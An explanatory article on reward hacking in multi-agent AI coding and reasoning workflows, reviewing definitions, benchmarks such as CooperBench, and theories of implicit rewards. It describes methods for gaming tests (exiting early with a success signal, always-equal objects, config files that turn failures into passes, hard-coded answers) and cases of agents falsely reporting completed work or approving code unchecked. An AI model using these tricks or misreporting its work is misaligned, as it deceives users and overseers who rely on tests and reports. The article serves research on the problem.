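# Reward hacking in multi-agent AI workflows

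## What counts as reward hacking when several agents share a task?

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a measured score without achieving what the people who chose the score wanted, or at the expense of it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with the well-known case of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. That case involves one program with one score, but many AI systems now divide a job among several language models, so that one plans, another writes and a third checks. Any of them can score well, or seem to have finished, by doing little, by passing on half-done work, or by taking a shortcut that spoils what another is trying to do. Some failures of this kind are plain mistakes, or misunderstandings between models that would each have done well alone, and don't count as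 reward hacking.

### Agents, workflows and hand-offs

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer lets it act in steps towards a task. At each step, it can run a program, search the web or message another model, then read what comes back and use it to choose the next step. A workflow is a group of agents with roles and an order of work, in which one agent's output is another's input.

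Sources define "workflow" differently. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* uses it for systems whose steps a programmer fixed in advance, and uses "agent" for models that direct their own process. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "workflow" for systems in which a model, not a programmer, decides the roles and their order. A broad sense that covers both kinds of system suits reward hacking better, since the problem only requires agents that depend on one another's output.

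The orchestrator is the model that defines the roles. It divides the task, creates or chooses other agents (its subagents) and combines their results. Anthropic built its Research product this way, with a lead agent that delegates to specialised subagents working in parallel. The guide also describes a simpler loop in which one model writes and another criticises.

A hand-off is the work and information that one agent passes to the next. A subagent usually has only the information in its instructions and whatever it finds itself, so even a capable agent can fail if the hand-off leaves out too much. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic's engineers say each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Their early agents started 50 subagents for simple queries and distracted each other with excessive updates.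 That was poor delegation rather than reward hacking, though the two can look much the same in a log of messages.

### A score that stands in for a goal

The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

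Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the proxies in current use by source: a model that predicts which answers human raters prefer, the judgement of a second AI model, or a mechanical check such as a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares the output with the expected one. All of them discard information. For example, a checker that looks only at the last line gives the same mark to a valid proof and a fabricated argument if both end in the correct answer.

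Skalse and colleagues turned the idea into a formal definition. Take two policies, A and B, and write J for the average total reward that a policy earns. The proxy and the true reward are hackable if, somewhere in the set of policies under consideration, there is a pair for which

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

The proxy ranks B above A, although A is better under the true goal. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

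Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the score counts only the attic. The robot then earns 1 point for cleaning the attic and nothing for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth 2 to the owner. If the score omits only the kitchen, a higher score never means less value to the owner. Roughly, an omission is harmless as long as the omitted parts together are never worth more than any part the score includes.

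Unhackable proxy rewards are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them rewards everything equally. Finite sets of policies allow some useful exceptions. Showing that a team's reward is hackable therefore shows very little, because hackability is a relation between two reward functions and does not describe what any agent did. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same point, that hackability does not determine whether the policy produced by training does good or harm.

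In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that the condition for a safe proxy is too restrictive to be practical. They instead define reward hacking relative to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of acting before anyone optimises the score. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, and reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. For instance, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people normally drive, but it can stop being one when a controller pushes speed as high as possible. The definition excludes scores that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and mediocre results that are no worse than the base policy's.

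This is difficult to apply to teams of agents because it requires comparing the team's behavior before and after a change. If developers trained the agents, they can use how the team behaved before training as the baseline. If they only wrote prompts, the right baseline is much less clear.

### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding systems often split work among three agents: one plans the solution, another writes the code and a third tests or reviews it. For example, a user might ask such a team for a program that reads her bank statements and totals her spending by month. The planner looks at the statements and writes instructions, the coder writes the program, and the reviewer accepts it or sends it back. At the end, an automatic test runs the program on a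 few sample files.

Four things can go wrong here that all look, from a distance, like an agent taking the easy way out.

- **Minimal effort.** The reviewer reads the opening lines of the program, runs nothing, and replies that everything looks correct.
- **An incomplete hand-off.** The planner has seen that one bank writes the day before the month and the other the month before the day. Its instructions to the coder mention only "dates".
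- **A short-term choice that costs another agent.** The program keeps crashing on odd entries, so the coder makes it skip every error silently. The coder's step now ends cleanly, and the reviewer has lost the messages that would have pointed to the fault.
- **Gaming the final test.** The coder submits something that makes the test report success whether or not the totals are right.

The last one exploits how test programs work, and Hu and colleagues study three versions of it. The submitted code can end the test run early with the signal for success, before the test program records any failure. It can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison comes out true. Or it can include a configuration file that changes failing results to passes.

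They count a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of these devices, passes the ordinary test and fails a stricter one, which runs the program in isolation and compares its answers directly. Both the device and the failed strict test are needed, because the device may sit in code that never runs and a program may fail the strict test for unrelated reasons. The criterion still misses a cruder trick, in which a coder writes the expected totals for the sample files straight into the program. That program passes both tests because they use the same inputs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists hard-coded answers of this kind among its examples of reward hacking.

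One agent working alone could game the final test, but the other three behaviours depend on someone else receiving the work. A separate line of theory deals with what the presence of others adds. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2018, Manheim (2019) gave an early statement of the view that several optimising agents fail in ways that one agent cannot. He uses the term "multi-agent optimisation failure" for cases where an agent that can do well in some circumstances damages its own outcome because of what other agents do, whether or not there is any malice.

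Manheim distinguishes five failure modes. In accidental steering, the combined actions of several agents change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate. In coordination failure, agents with compatible goals clash. The other three modes involve an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent exploits gaps in another agent's model of the situation. In input spoofing and filtering, it feeds that agent false or selected evidence, and in goal co-option, it takes control of the agent's reward, data or output.

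A small model shows why the number of agents matters in accidental steering. Suppose raising a score helps the real goal until the score reaches 10, and harms it after that. Three agents can each raise the score by 4, so none of them could pass 10 alone, but together they reach 12. In the bank-statement team, the planner might leave out the list of unusual entries, the coder might leave out the input checks, and the reviewer might skip one round of testing. The program would survive any one of these omissions but not all three, so no one agent could be identified as the cause of the failure.

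The classification applies only partly to workflows. Manheim assumes that agents optimise separately, without explicit coordination or advance knowledge of one another, whereas a planner and a coder exchange messages and have assigned roles. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 taxonomy, treats his paper as its closest predecessor but adds that over-optimisation does not account for every multi-agent risk.

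### Where the reward comes from

These behaviors count as reward hacking only if there is a reward. Researchers use "reward" to mean three different things, and the evidence they can offer differs for each.

An explicit reward is a number that a training procedure actually used. In Hu and colleagues' training runs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the ordinary test and on the format of the agent's reasoning. They used the strict test only for auditing. This setup gives strong evidence because the experimenters know exactly which score they optimised, can track it over time, and can compare it with a separate measure of the real goal.

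A stated payoff is a sentence in a prompt. For example, the reviewer may be told that it earns a point for every program it approves. The sentence does not change the model's weights, so an experiment of this sort measures how a model responds to the description of an incentive. That response may depend on the wording and on what the model learned earlier about points and games. The experiment can show that a model is ready to exploit a payoff, but it cannot establish what training on that payoff would produce. Behaviour can still drift towards a score without training, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which feedback loops led a model into reward hacking while its weights stayed fixed.

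An implicit reward is a goal that nobody wrote down for the role but that researchers infer from behaviour. The reviewer that approves at a glance acts as if short, agreeable answers were rewarded, and perhaps they were when human raters scored the model's replies during its general training. Ye and colleagues build a theory of workflow failure on this idea.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) defend the phrase "as if" with an argument familiar from economics. An agent need not literally maximise anything, so long as it makes the choices that a maximiser of some stated form would make. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. A quality that the evaluation measures gets the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is its worth to the designer, r is the reward attached to it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree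 to which evaluation drives behaviour. An unmeasured quality gets only (1 − λ)w. They derive from this that the agent will put too little effort into unmeasured qualities.

Suppose the user cares equally about a clearly written verdict and thorough testing, but the evaluation covers only the verdict. If w and r are 1 and λ is ½, the verdict has weight 1 and the testing has weight ½. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the reviewer puts 80 per cent of its effort into the verdict and 20 per cent into the testing, while the user would have preferred an even split. This result is deduced from premises that include evaluation steering the agent. How much it steers any particular reviewer has to be measured.

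Almost any behaviour fits some implicit reward if one chooses the reward afterwards. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. They also suggest varying the agent's budget and the costs it faces, to test whether its choices are consistent enough for a single objective to explain them. Without such a check, saying that "the agent was following an implicit reward" may only mean that it did poor work.

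### Telling it from incapacity and from miscoordination

An agent's behaviour counts as reward hacking only if three conditions hold: the agent could have done better with the information and tools it had; a score, a stated payoff or a learned tendency favoured what it did; and the intended goal suffered.

To test the reviewer that approved a faulty program, an investigator can give the same model the same program outside the team and ask it to look for faults. A fair comparison needs many runs, since these models vary from one run to the next. If the model still finds no faults, the approval was probably a failure of ability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise separates harms caused by agents competently pursuing their objectives from those caused by their incompetence or vulnerability.

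If the model does find the fault when working alone, the reviewer may have misunderstood its job, perhaps because the planner's message asked for "a check of the layout". That would be miscoordination, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines as the failure of agents to align their behaviour although they share a clear objective. To share an objective in this sense, the agents must rank all outcomes identically, like players on a team that wins a prize together or not at all. The same taxonomy uses "conflict" for failures to cooperate among agents with different goals.

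Whether a failure is miscoordination or conflict affects how to fix it. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as a "proper failure", which common standards and better error handling can reduce. It attributes conflict to what the individual agents are rewarded for, so conflict can persist through safety training. One could therefore rewrite the hand-off, leave every reward unchanged, and see whether the testing improves. An improvement would be suggestive evidence of miscoordination at best, because a clearer instruction may also steer an agent away from a shortcut. Changing the reward while keeping the instructions fixed tests more directly what favoured the behaviour, but this is hard to do with an implicit reward because there is no number to change.

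A reviewer that approves programs without testing them works against the goal if, over many jobs, it lets through more faulty programs than a reviewer that tests. One job isn't enough to judge by, because Skalse's and Laidlaw's definitions both compare averages. If the reviewer skipped testing and the program was right, it saved effort on that job without harming the user, which is not a fault.

Whether the planner's silence about the two date formats counts as reward hacking depends on facts outside the message. If the planner never received the second bank's statements, it could not have warned the coder. If it had them and assumed the coder did too, the two agents miscoordinated. If training had rewarded short plans, with no penalty when the coder later failed, the same one-word instruction would be a case of reward hacking.

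Authors often use the term more loosely than this. Ye and colleagues write that an agent's implicit goal can lead to reward hacking, including "effort minimization, incomplete hand-offs, and short-term decisions" that may harm other agents' goals. This list matches what people who run such systems complain about. They cite Skalse's definition of reward hacking, but that definition compares two reward functions, and nobody in these workflows had written a proxy reward for the planner or the reviewer. In their main experiments, they report accuracy on benchmarks in programming, data analysis, science and mathematics, and how well models can identify the agent responsible for a failure. They do not report how often an agent skimped on its part, passed on too little or harmed another's work for a quick gain.

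## What goes wrong in workflows whose agents were never trained together?

Developers usually build a workflow by prompting ordinary language models to take on roles. Nobody has trained these models to work together, and no score for the team's result changes their weights. When one of them stops early or checks carelessly, the cause must lie in its instructions, the design of the workflow, the limits of the model, or habits from its general training. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a count of such failures that later papers often build on.

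### Counting failures in recorded runs

Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 traces, the records of what agents wrote and did during a run, from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. They worked through 150 traces with expert annotators and used what they found to define 14 failure modes in three groups. They also built an automatic labeller from a language model to label more traces than people have time to read.

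The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94 per cent of the time. So people using the same definitions can reliably recognise a skipped check, though they may not know why the agent skipped it.

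*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reproduces the shares for the three groups from an earlier edition of the work, which was based on about 200 traces. Specification issues, such as ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles, made up 41.8 per cent of the failures, and mostly concern what the workflow's designers wrote. Misalignment between agents made up 36.9 per cent. This group includes withheld information and ignored input, but also several modes that have little to do with effort, such as drifting off the task. Problems with verifying the task, namely stopping early and skipped or faulty checks, made up 21.3 per cent.

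These are shares of failures, so they don't give the chance that an agent will skimp on a given job. To tell whether skimping causes failure, we would also need to know how often it happens in successful runs. If reviewers skip testing in 60 of 100 failed runs and also in 60 of 100 successful ones, skipping doesn't explain the failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which offers a newer taxonomy, has the same limitation because it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. It also allows several labels per run, since one failure can have several interacting causes.

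### Two coding agents against one

A better way to measure how much teamwork hurts performance is to give the same job to a team and to a single agent. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 652 programming tasks. Each task starts from a real open-source program and two features that a developer might want to add. The researchers wrote a joint solution to prove that the features are compatible, but in 77 per cent of tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict in the code.

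Each agent implements one feature, cannot see the other feature's description, and works on its own copy of the code. The two agents can message each other at any time, and each may take up to 100 actions. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. In the solo condition, one agent implements both features. The table gives the number of tasks that succeeded.

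| Model | One agent | Two agents | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report the drop as 30 per cent in their abstract, around 50 per cent for the leading models in their introduction, and 41 per cent in an appendix that averages over levels of difficulty. Calculated from the raw counts, the drop is 46 per cent across the five models. In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

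Part of the drop comes from the set-up, because a single agent is given both features and has nothing to merge, while each member of a pair starts with half the specification. The solo results show that the model could write the code for many of the failed tasks, but not that it could coordinate, which is the separate ability Khatua and colleagues think is missing.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages to each other, but GPT-5 succeeded on 27.9 per cent of tasks with or without the messaging tool. Messages did reduce clashes between the agents' work. With them, GPT-5's success rate after an ordinary merge rose from 13.9 to 20.4 per cent, but this advantage disappeared once automatic repair had resolved the simpler clashes in both conditions.

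The prompt may have contributed to this pattern. It told each agent that it "must prevent any merge conflicts" and gave detailed rules for dividing files by line number, but much less guidance on making the two features work together. This misplaced emphasis seems a simpler explanation than the agents treating a clean merge as a proxy for a working program, although a clean merge is easier to recognise. The agents were following an instruction to prevent conflicts, and the same prompt told them to implement the feature.

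One pair of agents was extending a function that sorts items into groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. One agent was adding a setting that controls whether capital letters matter, and correctly had it off by default. The other reported that it was on by default, and neither noticed the discrepancy despite their long exchange.

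### Three failed runs

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs by hand to find out why coordination had broken down. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly announced its work and its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised, or the two never reached an agreement that either could check. In the remaining 26 per cent, communication failed, for instance when an agent did not answer a direct question. Of these failures, the broken promises look most like effort minimisation, in which an agent does less than its part requires while appearing to have done it.

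In one such run, an agent wrote that it would add two parameters to a constructor, the code that sets up a new object. It later sent its partner a message with a tick beside the claim that it had added both. After the merge, the constructor had only one of them, and the tests failed. The partner couldn't see the agent's copy of the program, so it had to rely on the false report. The agent could probably have done better, since adding the second parameter is no harder than adding the first, but the message and merged file aren't enough to tell whether it never wrote the line or the merge lost it. There is also no evidence in the run that the false report was rewarded.

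In a second run, the problem was unneeded extra work rather than laziness. One agent was adding a pattern for recognising a type of identifier, and warned its partner that there would be a conflict if both of them added it. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's pattern. The merged program kept the partner's version, which was wrong, and the first agent's tests failed. Since the partner had been warned and could have left the pattern alone, the most natural reading is miscoordination, with both agents trying to get a clean merge in incompatible ways.

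The third case comes from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies teams of agents that estimate probabilities. One team worked as a pipeline, with each agent passing its output to the next. The later agents did not check whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance, and the team still gave a confident probability, which could harm anyone who relied on it. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a reviewer who approves work without looking at it. However, the missing check does not show that the later agents would have recognised weak evidence, or that anything favoured a confident answer over a cautious one. A single forecast also cannot show how far the team fell short of its goal.

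### What can cause a skipped check

The reviewer in the bank-statement team approved a program without running it, and an annotator would give this failure the same label whichever of three possible causes lay behind it. The instruction may have been vague, such as "look over the code", which doesn't clearly include testing it. Old messages may have filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so that the request to run the tests dropped out. Or general training may have left the model with a tendency to give short answers.

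A reviewer agent may skip a test because its instructions are unclear, because the message history is too long, or because it has learned to prefer skipping it. A clearer instruction should fix the first problem, and a shorter message history should fix the second. If the reviewer still skips the test after both changes, and also skips it when working outside the team, a learned preference becomes more plausible. Ye and colleagues favour an explanation of this last kind, but a count of skipped checks supports it no more than the other two.

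Some evidence suggests that instructions matter. Khatua and colleagues revised their prompt repeatedly before the main experiment because, in early versions, agents treated coordination as optional and many didn't attempt it until they had started coding. Explaining that the two copies would later be merged moved most of this coordination to the planning stage. Agents often ignored instructions worded as optional, but requiring a final status message reduced incomplete hand-offs. Some of the earlier incomplete hand-offs could easily be mistaken for shirking. However, the better prompt helped only marginally overall, and the results in the table come from its final version, so poor wording can't be the main cause of the drop.

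Some teams fail because the model does not follow the required output format. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing multi-agent methods, includes an analysis of a system called AgentVerse running on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model. AgentVerse first asks the model to name a set number of team members in a fixed format. On a set of mathematics problems, 57 per cent of the failures were format errors, which left the team with no final answer. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, but it shows that a count of unfinished tasks can make format errors hard to tell apart from a team giving up early.

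Other failures are harder to attribute to a lack of ability. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) finds that many of them occur after the model has named the problem. A reviewer that writes "this date format may be wrong" and then approves the program was clearly able to notice the fault. It may have thought the fault was minor, deferred to the coder, or chosen the easier way to finish. Distinguishing these explanations would require varying the circumstances, for example by giving the reviewer authority to reject the work and seeing whether it does.

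### Tests of social loafing

Social loafing is psychologists' term for people's tendency to put in less effort as their group grows, because responsibility seems to be spread among everyone. The related Ringelmann effect is a decline in each person's contribution as the group grows, which can also happen because people get in each other's way. To separate the two causes, researchers can tell a person that others are working alongside when nobody is. Any drop in contribution must then come from the person's reduced effort.

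*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The researchers simulate the model's teammates, with no live exchange of messages, and test whether the model keeps to its own judgement. They report that independent reasoning gives way to compliance at roughly two on a measure they call the interaction depth limit. They call the effect "cognitive loafing", but they measure whether the model detects conflicts, weighs evidence and judges independently. A model that adopts a mistaken majority view may have worked just as hard as one that rejects it, so the results are better evidence of conformity than of reduced effort.

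A different approach is to ask how many independent agents a team is really worth. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a scaling law for this "effective team size", and *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes such measures as a recent import from psychology. An effective size far below the real one need not mean that anyone is slacking. Suppose a team averages the estimates of N agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another. By a standard result in statistics, the average is then only as precise as that of

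N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. For ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8. Copies of one model are likely to share many errors, so the eighth or ninth copy may add almost nothing however hard it works.

A more direct test would give a reviewer the same program, instructions and information in every run, but tell it in half of them that two other reviewers will also check the program. Experimenters would count the tests it ran and the faults it found. If it ran fewer tests when told about the other reviewers, that would show that knowing about them reduces effort. This might still be a sensible division of labour, because a reviewer who knows that two others will check has good reason to check less. It would be a failure only if the harm from the additional faults the team missed outweighed the benefit of the effort saved.

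### Do newer models still fail in this way?

The gap between one agent and two looks smaller with a later model than with the 2025 models in the CooperBench table. *Relic* (2026) analyses runs of GPT-5.5 on the same 652 tasks. A single agent succeeded on 55.5 per cent of them and two equal partners on 50.5 per cent, a relative drop of 9 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-5. The GPT-5.5 pairs also worked with git, a tool for sharing and combining versions of code, which may explain part of the improvement. *Relic* also reports that a stricter check left only 469 valid tasks. On those, the pair still did worse than the single agent, scoring 59.1 per cent against 66.3 per cent.

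A team with a lead agent and members did better than either, scoring 61.8 per cent on the full set and 74.4 per cent on the valid tasks. It seems that whether a team helps at all can depend on how it divides its work. Some of the gain over a single agent may come from additional work rather than better organisation.

Teams also did well in an earlier study by Ye and colleagues, who tested three older Claude models and GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks each. Before the researchers applied their own remedy, the team scored higher than the single agent in 19 of the 24 comparisons. One exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a data-analysis benchmark, where the single agent scored 15.2 per cent and the team 10.5 per cent. Most of the benchmarks consist of separate questions with short answers, which need much less merging than two sets of changes to one program.

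*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested models as orchestrators on 400 problems. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer by itself, and had to create subagents from a pool of other models. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 in this role and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5, while the models in the pool averaged between 17.9 and 24.4 alone. Those scores compare different models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both roles. It averaged 33.1 as orchestrator, where it could also call on the rest of the pool, and 23.8 alone. On a task that involved downloading batches of files, it did worse as orchestrator, scoring 34.3 compared with 40.1 alone. The models were consistently worse at combining subagents' results than at dividing or assigning the work.

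Results from simulated physical tasks are similarly mixed. In *MECoBench* (2026), most models, especially the weaker ones, did better when an optional second agent joined, but the InternVL3.5 models did worse despite performing well alone. In *CoCoBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held fairly steady as teams grew from two agents to four, while weaker open-weight models declined more sharply.

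Newer models aren't uniformly better at working together, however. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tests whether agents with a shared store of information use it to coordinate without being told to. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 simulated worlds. In a replication, Claude Haiku 4.5 also coordinated in 50 of 50, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 4 of 50. The two Claude models had different effort settings in the original experiment, so the difference may have more to do with effort than with model generation.

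## Can a goal that nobody wrote down explain these failures?

Ye and colleagues trace failures like these to implicit rewards, which agents bring from general training. If the reviewer in the bank-statement team is told only to "check the code", it has to guess how much a missed fault would matter and whether a slow, thorough review is better than a quick one. In their account, the model guesses using the values of a general assistant, which can be wrong for a reviewer.

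Such a reviewer lacks information about its role's priorities. It may also lack facts about the task, such as the banks' date formats. Feedback that improves a team's score may supply either kind, so a higher score doesn't show which was missing.

### How an agent could misread its role

Ye and colleagues treat each agent as if it were estimating a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a value. The agent starts with a prior, its belief about this function before it reads anything about the job. It then updates that belief using its role description and the messages so far. By Bayes' rule, the updated belief, or posterior, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is how probable this evidence would be if the role had a given utility function.

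Suppose a model starts out 90 per cent sure that a reviewer should be quick and 10 per cent sure that it should be thorough, and that a user who wants thoroughness is twice as likely to write "check the code" as one who wants speed. Reading that instruction raises the model's belief in thoroughness only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18 per cent. Planner, coder and reviewer are often copies of one model, so they start from nearly the same prior, and a role description with little detail changes their beliefs only slightly. Agents with different roles then end up with similar beliefs and behave alike, which Ye and colleagues call posterior collapse.

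Their theorem on role beliefs limits how far apart two such agents can be. The difference between their posteriors is at most

δ = κ(2ε_π + ε_ℓ),

where ε_π is the difference between the two priors, ε_ℓ is the difference between the likelihoods, and κ is a multiplier that grows as the evidence becomes less probable under the agents' beliefs. With ε_π = 0.02, ε_ℓ = 0.01 and κ = 2, δ is 0.1. The theorem then has the two agents choosing different actions at most 10 per cent of the time. If their roles require different actions, a choice they share can be right for only one of them, so at least one errs at least 90 per cent of the time. This applies to the pair and not to each agent. If the shared choice suits the planner half the time and the reviewer half the time, each could be wrong in only 45 per cent of cases.

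The arithmetic is sound if the agents choose the same action, but similar beliefs don't guarantee that they will. Two agents with identical beliefs might consider testing and approving equally good, each pick at random, and act differently half the time. The proof also treats weak evidence as keeping the agents' beliefs together, although in the formula weak evidence makes κ larger and the guarantee looser. Above all, the theorem assumes that a role description hardly changes the model's prior, which only an experiment can establish.

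A second theorem concerns decisive errors. In Ye and colleagues' use, a decisive error is the point, identified by agent and step, at which a run departs from the best course. In the mathematics, it is any choice that differs from the best available action. If M actions are equally likely to be the best one, and the evidence carries I bits of information about which it is, the probability of such an error is at least

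1 − (I + 1)/log₂M.

One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options. With eight possible actions, log₂M is 3, so half a bit of evidence gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1.5/3, or 50 per cent. With only two actions, the bound is zero or negative, so it doesn't limit the error rate of a reviewer that can only approve or reject.

The bound applies to any agent, whatever it values. A perfectly conscientious reviewer with half a bit of evidence would also be wrong at least half the time. The theorem therefore supports an explanation based on missing facts just as well as one based on an unwritten goal.

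### Do agents with different roles behave alike?

Ye and colleagues tested for posterior collapse by giving three agents different roles on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. One was to solve the problem, another to check the solution without solving it again, and the third only to format the answer. GPT-4o judged what each agent did. In 58.3 per cent of 90 comparisons, two agents did essentially the same thing, and only 34.2 per cent of turns matched the agent's role. People checked 50 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 96 per cent of them.

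This is a lot of overlap, though well short of the 90 per cent in the worked example. The checker may have overlapped with the solver because it solved the problem again, in which case it ignored its role but saved no effort, so the overlap isn't evidence of laziness. The account can explain a reviewer that does too little only if we also assume that general training favours doing little, which this experiment did not measure.

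Other researchers have found similar convergence. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that when models are given many different personas, much of the difference between the personas disappears, and it calls alignment training a plausible but unproven contributor. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that teams converge in coding, hiring and peer review. It also finds that mixing different models in one team brought no noticeable benefit, which is awkward for Ye and colleagues. If agents behaved alike because they were copies of one model, a mixed team should be more varied. Different models may have similar habits because their training is similar, or the agents may converge by reading each other's messages. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their assumption of similar priors only on teams built from a single model.

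Even when agents confuse their roles, the confusion may cause few of their failures. In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the agents of ChatDev, a team modelled on a software company, to keep to their assigned roles. With a Qwen model, the rate at which agents overstepped their roles fell from 46.4 to 8.4 per cent, but the success rate rose only from 67.7 to 69.1 per cent. With a Llama model, overstepping fell from 43.4 to 0.2 per cent, and success rose from 61.7 to 67.6 per cent. Most of the failures remained with both models. The measure of role clarity compares the meaning of an agent's output with its role description, so some agents may have learned to sound like their role without performing it better.

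### Feeding the record of a run back to the team

Ye and colleagues' remedy, Agentic Evidence Attribution, has a model read the trace of the team's own run. The model rates the collaboration from 1 to 5, names the agent that made the worst mistake and the step where it happened, gives a reason, and rewrites that agent's instructions. The team then tries again using this feedback.

The researchers tried two sources of feedback. One is self-reflection, in which the model that plays the agents also reviews the trace. The other is AEA-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters that they trained on annotated traces. Claude 4 Opus drafted the annotations, and five human experts checked and corrected them. On a benchmark of failed runs, AEA-4B identified the right agent 61 per cent of the time and the right step 33 per cent, so its feedback probably often points to the wrong step.

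The table gives their accuracy scores for GPT-4o, in per cent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team | Team with self-reflection | Team with AEA-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.7 | 91.5 | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| DataBench (data analysis) | 27.3 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| SciBench, chemistry | 73.2 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| SciBench, physics | 82.4 | 61.8 | 71.0 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
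| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

AEA-4B improved the team's score on five of the six benchmarks and did not change it on the sixth. In physics, however, the improved team still did worse than GPT-4o alone.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to explain with a single cause. Self-reflection raised its team's score on DataBench from 10.5 to 29.3 but lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 40.0 to 16.7. AEA-4B raised the DataBench score to 35.6 and left the AIME 2024 score at 40.0. Ye and colleagues argue that a model reviewing its own team shares the prior that led to the mistake, so it tends to justify the mistake. That could explain the AIME result, but if so, the same model's feedback should not have helped so much with data analysis.

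Claude's score on AIME 2024 fell by seven problems, from 12 correct to 5. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs on small tests like this. If both of Claude's scores varied that much independently, the standard deviation of the difference would be between 7 and 21 points, so a 23-point fall could be anything from ordinary luck to a clear effect. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) raises the same problem with single scores on AIME 2025, which also has 30 questions. The wider pattern is somewhat more persuasive, because self-reflection lowered five of the six AIME scores across Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

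The failure of self-reflection is odd because the reviewing model's prompt included the correct answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 benefited from self-correction when the correct answer determined when they stopped, but got worse when they had to decide for themselves. A later benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), found that self-correction can help, especially on complex problems, though it does less for models already trained to reason at length. Even with the correct answer, Ye and colleagues' reviewers often gave failed runs a 4 or a 5. In one case, the team got a geometry problem wrong, but the reviewer named no mistake and called the collaboration excellent.

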